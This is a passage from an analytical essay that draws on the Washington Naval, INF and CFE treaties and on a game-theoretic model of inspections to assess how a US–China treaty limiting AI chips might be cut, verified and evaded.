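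Setting dates for a build-up has its attraction, but states may change their minds by the time the dates arrive. Japan accepted the American cruisers partly because they would come late, and prepared to leave the treaty system before they came. Similarly, a lagging state may sign to gain the right to build, and a leading state to gain years of delay, but each may reconsider when the dates arrive. Tying each step to faster detection rather than to a date would protect the leading state better, but would also give it a motive to keep saying that the inspectors were not ready.

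### Where chips differ from ships and missiles

Ships and missiles last for decades. The London treaty barred a state from replacing a new cruiser until it was 20 years old, and the United States still deploys the Minuteman III, a missile it first fielded in 1970. If chips last five years, a state would replace its whole stock within one term of an agreement like SALT I, and it could upgrade with each replacement.

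This makes the SALT mistake easier to repeat. Suppose a treaty allowed each state 3 million chips of any kind, and both replaced their H100s with B200s, which are about 2.5 times as powerful. The count would not change, but breakout time would fall from 96 days to 39. Counting in H100-equivalents prevents this, much as a limit on throw weight would have prevented the Soviet Union from exploiting its larger missiles. It does not cover better algorithms, which inspectors cannot detect by looking at the chips, just as satellites cannot detect better guidance by looking at a missile.

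The one-for-one replacement rule in SALT I has the same limitation. It held the Soviet total almost constant while new submarine tubes replaced old silos. A chip treaty would need to use computing power to compare retired chips with their replacements. It could also follow the SALT II rule on MIRVs and count every chip at its full capability, even one the owner had slowed down or disconnected, because the owner could reverse those changes.

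Chips age quickly, so a buildup of chips is less permanent than a buildup of missiles, provided that somebody controls the chip factories. Negotiators in the 1970s did not have this advantage, because a state that stops buying missiles keeps its arsenal for a generation.

However, a lagging state could build up AI chips faster than states built up warships, which would give rivals less time to notice and respond. The United States took nine years to fill its heavy cruiser allowance, and Germany never came close to its surface limit in the four years before it denounced the agreement. The lagging state in the worked example needs little more than three years to fill its allowance, and less if it imports chips in bulk. Shipyards were hard to hide, and satellites alone could count missile silos because silos are large and fixed. Satellites would also find the biggest data centers, but verifying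 a ceiling on chips would require inspectors from the beginning.

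## Treaties in which the stronger side cut more

SALT II and New START required the side with more weapons to cut more, but the cuts were modest. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 required much larger cuts. They are the closest precedents for a deep cut in American chips.

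### Washington, 1922

After the First World War Britain still had the largest navy, but the United States was building one that would overtake it. In November 1921 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap most of the new American ships. The United States would give up 15 unfinished capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), on which it had already spent more than $330 million (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). It would also scrap 15 older ships, according to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*. Britain and Japan would make sacrifices of their own, and nobody would start a new capital ship for ten years.

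| Thousands of tons | New ships given up | Old ships scrapped | Fleet left under the offer | Fleet left under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 618 | 228 | 501 | 526 |
| Britain | 172 | 411 | 604 | 559 |
| Japan | 289 | 160 | 300 | 301 |

If all three countries had scrapped their old ships but finished the new ones in the table, the United States would have had about 1.12 million tons, Britain 780,000 and Japan 590,000. The American fleet would have been 1.4 times the size of Britain's and 1.9 times the size of Japan's. The treaty instead set long-term limits of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. The United States gave up the lead over Britain that it would have gained by finishing its new ships, and a little of its advantage over Japan.

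The final terms differed from the offer because Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship. Japan kept the ship, and in return the United States could finish two of its battleships and Britain could build two. The treaty also let each country convert two ships due to be scrapped into aircraft carriers. Of its 15 unfinished ships, the United States completed two as battleships, turned two into carriers and destroyed 11.

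The treaty provided for no inspectors. Its text (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) gave each navy six months to make a condemned ship useless for war by removing its guns, ammunition, radio and other equipment, along with either its armor or its engines. The navy then had another year to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. In November 1924, the US Navy sank the *Washington*, a battleship it had launched three years earlier. Other governments could follow this through spies and newspapers, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide.

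The limits on capital ships lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) blames the treaty for slowing British and American rearmament in the 1930s. The treaty probably contributed, but the Depression had left both governments short of money for ships anyway.

### The INF Treaty, 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy American missiles in Europe in response. In 1981, before any had arrived, President Reagan offered to cancel them if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The Soviet government refused to trade deployed missiles for planned ones. The American missiles began to arrive in 1983, and four years later the two sides agreed to eliminate all their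 ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers.

The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and both finished by the end of May 1991. The United States, the weaker side, had in effect leveled up by deploying its own missiles before both sides went down to zero. Without that deployment, the Soviet Union would have had much less reason to agree.

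Inspectors from each country counted the other's missiles at the start and watched their destruction. Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, describes the first elimination of a Soviet missile, at which the American team measured an SS-20 inside its canister to confirm it was the right type. Crews blew missiles up, burned their stages or cut them in half, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Each country could first remove and keep its missiles' nuclear warheads and guidance systems. Over three years the United States carried out more than 400 inspections and the Soviet Union more than 230.

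The treaty was a model for later agreements, including START I and the CFE Treaty, according to a summary by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. By 2013 the United States was raising concerns about Russian violations, and it withdrew in 2019.

### The CFE Treaty, 1990

The CFE Treaty set equal ceilings on the weapons that NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could hold between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The preamble of the *CFE Treaty* (1990) makes eliminating the ability to launch a surprise attack "a matter of high priority", so the treaty's purpose is similar to that of a limit on breakout capacity. The figures below come from *Reduction Years*, a chapter of an official American history. NATO's holdings include the weapons it acquired when Germany reunified.

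| Weapons | NATO had | Warsaw Pact had | Ceiling for each | NATO cut | Warsaw Pact cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 25,091 | 33,191 | 20,000 | 5,949 | 13,191 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 34,453 | 42,949 | 30,000 | 4,631 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,620 | 26,953 | 20,000 | 2,334 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 5,939 | 8,372 | 6,800 | 0 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,736 | 1,701 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

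The CFE Treaty required the Warsaw Pact to cut 34,665 weapons and NATO 12,914. Most of NATO's share was former East German equipment, and NATO had also chosen limits below the treaty's ceilings. The Congressional Budget Office, in a 1991 memorandum printed with Woolsey's *CFE Treaty Called "Some Reasonable and Decent Fences"*, calculated that without the East German weapons the treaty required NATO to cut only about 3,700. The ceiling for aircraft was above NATO's holdings, so the treaty required the stronger side to cut and also allowed NATO, the weaker side, to build up slightly.

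The Soviet Union avoided much of the destruction by moving more than 57,000 weapons east of the Urals before it signed. That was about a third of what the Warsaw Pact would otherwise have had in the treaty area. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) says American officials had expected the Soviet Union to destroy some 100,000 weapons, but the treaty required it to destroy about 23,000. Some of the weapons left in Soviet withdrawals already under way, but the committee thought others were moved so the Soviet military could keep them. The Soviet Union's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* reported that 29,500 were in storage.

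NATO governments delayed ratification until Moscow promised to destroy at least 14,500 of the weapons it had moved. Inspectors had no access to the area where the weapons had been taken, so NATO relied on satellites. Russia did not finish destroying the tanks until 2003, a dozen years after the promise, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*.

NATO could send inspectors to watch any reduction west of the Urals, and the host had no right to refuse. Inspectors could also ask to visit undeclared sites. A state could refuse these requests, but according to *Inspections and Verification*, it then had to provide all reasonable assurance that the site held no weapons limited by the treaty. By the end of 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 52,000 weapons and carried out over 4,000 inspections.

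The treaty balanced two alliances, and one of them dissolved within a year of the signing. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the Warsaw Pact's ground forces in central Europe had an advantage of about 1.5 to 1 over NATO's in 1988, but after the cuts NATO would have an advantage of 1.7 to 1 over the Soviet Union alone. Several former Warsaw Pact members later joined NATO. The parties signed an updated treaty in 1999, but NATO members refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and NATO members then suspended their own participation.

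A chip treaty between the United States and China could break down in the same way. If the two countries had equal stocks but American allies built large ones, Chinese leaders would see themselves falling behind again. The treaty would be less likely to break down if it limited the allies' stocks from the start, or required a review when those stocks reached a certain size.

### Why the stronger side agreed

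Cost mattered in all three cases. Congress was reluctant to keep paying for the American battleships, so Hughes may have given up ships the country would never have finished. By the late 1980s the Soviet economy could hardly support the army it had. The motive to save money is much weaker for chips because chips, unlike battleships, earn money. It might become stronger if companies built more data centers than their customers would pay for. The companies might then welcome a government offer to buy the surplus.

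Hughes also argued that finishing the ships the United States was building would bring no lasting lead, because rivals would match them. The Soviet Union had a more immediate reason to make the larger cuts in 1987, because American missiles in Europe could reach its territory within minutes. China cannot put comparable pressure on the United States while Huawei produces so much less computing power than Nvidia. That could change if China learned to make advanced chips in quantity, or developed some other threat to American interests that it could offer to give up in exchange.

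Domestic politics is more promising. Hughes's offer surprised the admirals at the conference and was so popular that they could do little to stop it. At later conferences, naval officers had more influence and progress was slower, according to Goldstein and Maurer. An American president could make a similar surprise offer if voters became frightened of AI. But the chip owners would have time to resist, because a treaty would need the Senate's approval and probably money for compensation.

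The naval treaty was also part of a wider settlement. Britain gave up its alliance with Japan, which had worried the United States, and several countries signed agreements on China and the Pacific. The United States, Britain and Japan promised not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines. This promise made a smaller fleet more acceptable to Japan. The CFE Treaty accompanied the reunification of Germany and the Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe. A chip agreement could also be part of a bargain over tariffs, export controls or Taiwan. That would give the United States something in return for its chips, but a dispute over any part could cause the rest to fail.

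*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage. A cut in chips would probably also need supporters with different motives. Some might fear AI itself, while others might want inspectors in China or a permanent limit on Chinese production.

Fear of AI itself has no close parallel in these treaties. Battleships threatened a country's enemies, and the country could expect to be safer with more battleships, at least until its rivals caught up. A government that thinks it may lose control of its own AI has a reason to cut even if its rival poses no threat, though it would still want the rival to cut too.

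### Destroying chips in front of witnesses

These treaties suggest ways to improve on matching chips to a register and watching them be destroyed. Owners could send their surplus chips to a few plants, where inspectors would also test a sample to confirm they were real and working, much as treaty inspectors measured the SS-20 in its canister. Disabling chips before destroying them, as navies did with ships, would bring much of the benefit sooner.

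The United States sent 129 teams of inspectors to watch the Soviet Union destroy 1,846 missiles, or about 14 missiles per team. At that rate, watching the destruction of the 9 million chips that the leading state gives up in the worked example would take about 630,000 visits. Stationing permanent teams at the plants that destroy the chips would be far more practical, and the Soviet Union used only eight sites to destroy its missiles.

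Inspectors would also have to decide which parts must be destroyed. The INF Treaty let the owners keep the warheads, which was reasonable because a warhead was of little use as an intermediate-range weapon without a missile to carry it. The chips are the valuable part of a server, so a state that scrapped the racks and cables but kept the chips could rebuild quickly. Converting chips to a permitted use is one of the gentler ways to reduce a stock, but the converted chips could prove more valuable than they were in their original use. The two half-built battle cruisers that became the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were probably worth more in the Second World War than they would have been as battle cruisers.

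The Soviet weapons moved beyond the Urals are the most worrying precedent. If the leading state in the example moved a third of its 10 million chips abroad before the count, it would have 3.3 million outside the treaty area, more than three times its permitted stock. Soviet tanks would have had to travel more than 1,500 miles to threaten NATO again, but engineers could use chips in a foreign data center over the internet without moving them. An agreement should therefore count chips by owner as well as by location, and base each side's cuts on its holdings on a date before the talks began.

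Negotiators should also expect to argue about the starting figures. In early 1989 the Warsaw Pact published figures it said showed "rough parity" with NATO, which had recently claimed that the Pact had an overwhelming advantage (the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*). After the signing, some NATO officials thought the Soviet Union had understated its total by as many as 40,000 weapons. Within three months American intelligence had narrowed the difference to 2,000 or 3,000. A similar dispute over chips would probably be harder to resolve, because chips are much harder to find than tanks.

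### When inspections are themselves a threat

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to arms limits, even when the limits would save them all money, because they are unwilling to accept full inspections. Letting inspectors go anywhere could remove the fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, but the inspectors might also learn things that would help an enemy in a war or an arms race.

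In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches. The first will keep to a deal only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects the program if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is what both sides together gain from the deal. *G* is how much better off a successful cheater is than one that has been caught, *k* is the cost of the program, and *δ* is how much a state values the next period compared with this one. The left-hand side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain.

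Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.99. If a secret program has a 10% chance of success in each period, inspectors need at least a 39% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, they need at least a 94% chance. Leveling up to 10 million chips each makes a breakout ten times as fast as at 1 million, so it would require much more intrusive monitoring.

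In the model, monitoring also has an upper limit. Beyond some point, the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack or start an arms race than keep to the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than that, no deal is possible.

In the interwar negotiations, governments limited battleships because they could count them without inspectors. They needed close inspection to tell military aircraft from civilian ones, or soldiers from other men of military age. Britain opposed such inspection partly because inspectors would have seen how few supplies it had. The INF talks changed course when the United States dropped its demand for "anytime anywhere" inspections and proposed instead to monitor a single missile factory with a sensor that could recognize banned missiles without revealing the design of others.

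Iraq is a more troubling case. Before the 2003 war, Saddam Hussein obstructed visits to palaces and security offices, largely because he feared that the United States would use the information to overthrow him. American officials wrongly took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. If China refused to open a military data center, the United States could make the same mistake.

Coe and Vaynman cite internal documents showing that officials worried about what inspectors would see. It is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome. Gorbachev accepted inspections while he was changing almost every other part of Soviet foreign policy, so he may have become more willing to make a deal before he became less worried about the risks.

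For chips, the problem is probably mild when inspectors only count or destroy them, because private companies own most American data centers and a retired chip reveals little. The problem gets much worse when inspectors need to know what the remaining chips are doing, because the same machines may hold valuable AI models or do military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) points out that states also do not want to limit valuable civilian uses of a technology.

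A deep cut trades some of those uses for less intrusive inspection. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could in principle have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and then checked compliance without inspectors, but nobody wanted to give up cars for that. Leveling down is a milder version of the same trade, because when each state has fewer chips, inspectors have to account for a much smaller share of what the chips are doing.

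The model also implies that if inspections were perfect and revealed nothing else, a deal would be possible even if the response to cheating were slow. The watching state would see the violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. This assumes that the watching state has not disarmed. A leading state that has scrapped nine tenths of its chips is worse off if the deal fails, so it needs enough warning time to respond, as well as good inspectors.

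### The offers that failed

Three treaties cannot show how often a stronger side agrees to cut more, because failed negotiations leave no treaty to study. At The Hague in 1899 and 1907, governments discussed limiting arms but passed only resolutions saying the subject deserved attention. NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated over troops in central Europe from 1973 to 1989 without agreeing on cuts, partly because they disputed how many troops the East had. Coe and Vaynman also cite the interwar talks on land and air forces and a 1964 American proposal to freeze nuclear missiles, which failed because satellites could not yet verify it well enough. Nobody has a complete list of failed offers, let alone ones that governments considered but never made.

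Even the successes may make treaties look more effective than they are. The CFE Treaty allowed the United States to keep about 13,000 weapons in Europe, but by November 1995 the country had only 4,718 there, because the Cold War had ended and many units had been sent to the Gulf War. Russia also cut its forces for reasons that had little to do with the treaty. A stronger side may agree to cuts mainly when it no longer wants the weapons, whereas American companies still want more chips.

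A refusal is not strong evidence that a government will keep refusing, either. The Soviet government rejected the elimination of its intermediate-range missiles in 1981 but accepted it in 1987, after the United States had deployed its own missiles in Europe and Gorbachev had come to power. If the United States rejected a cut in its chips today, it might accept one later if China had more chips or more Americans feared AI.
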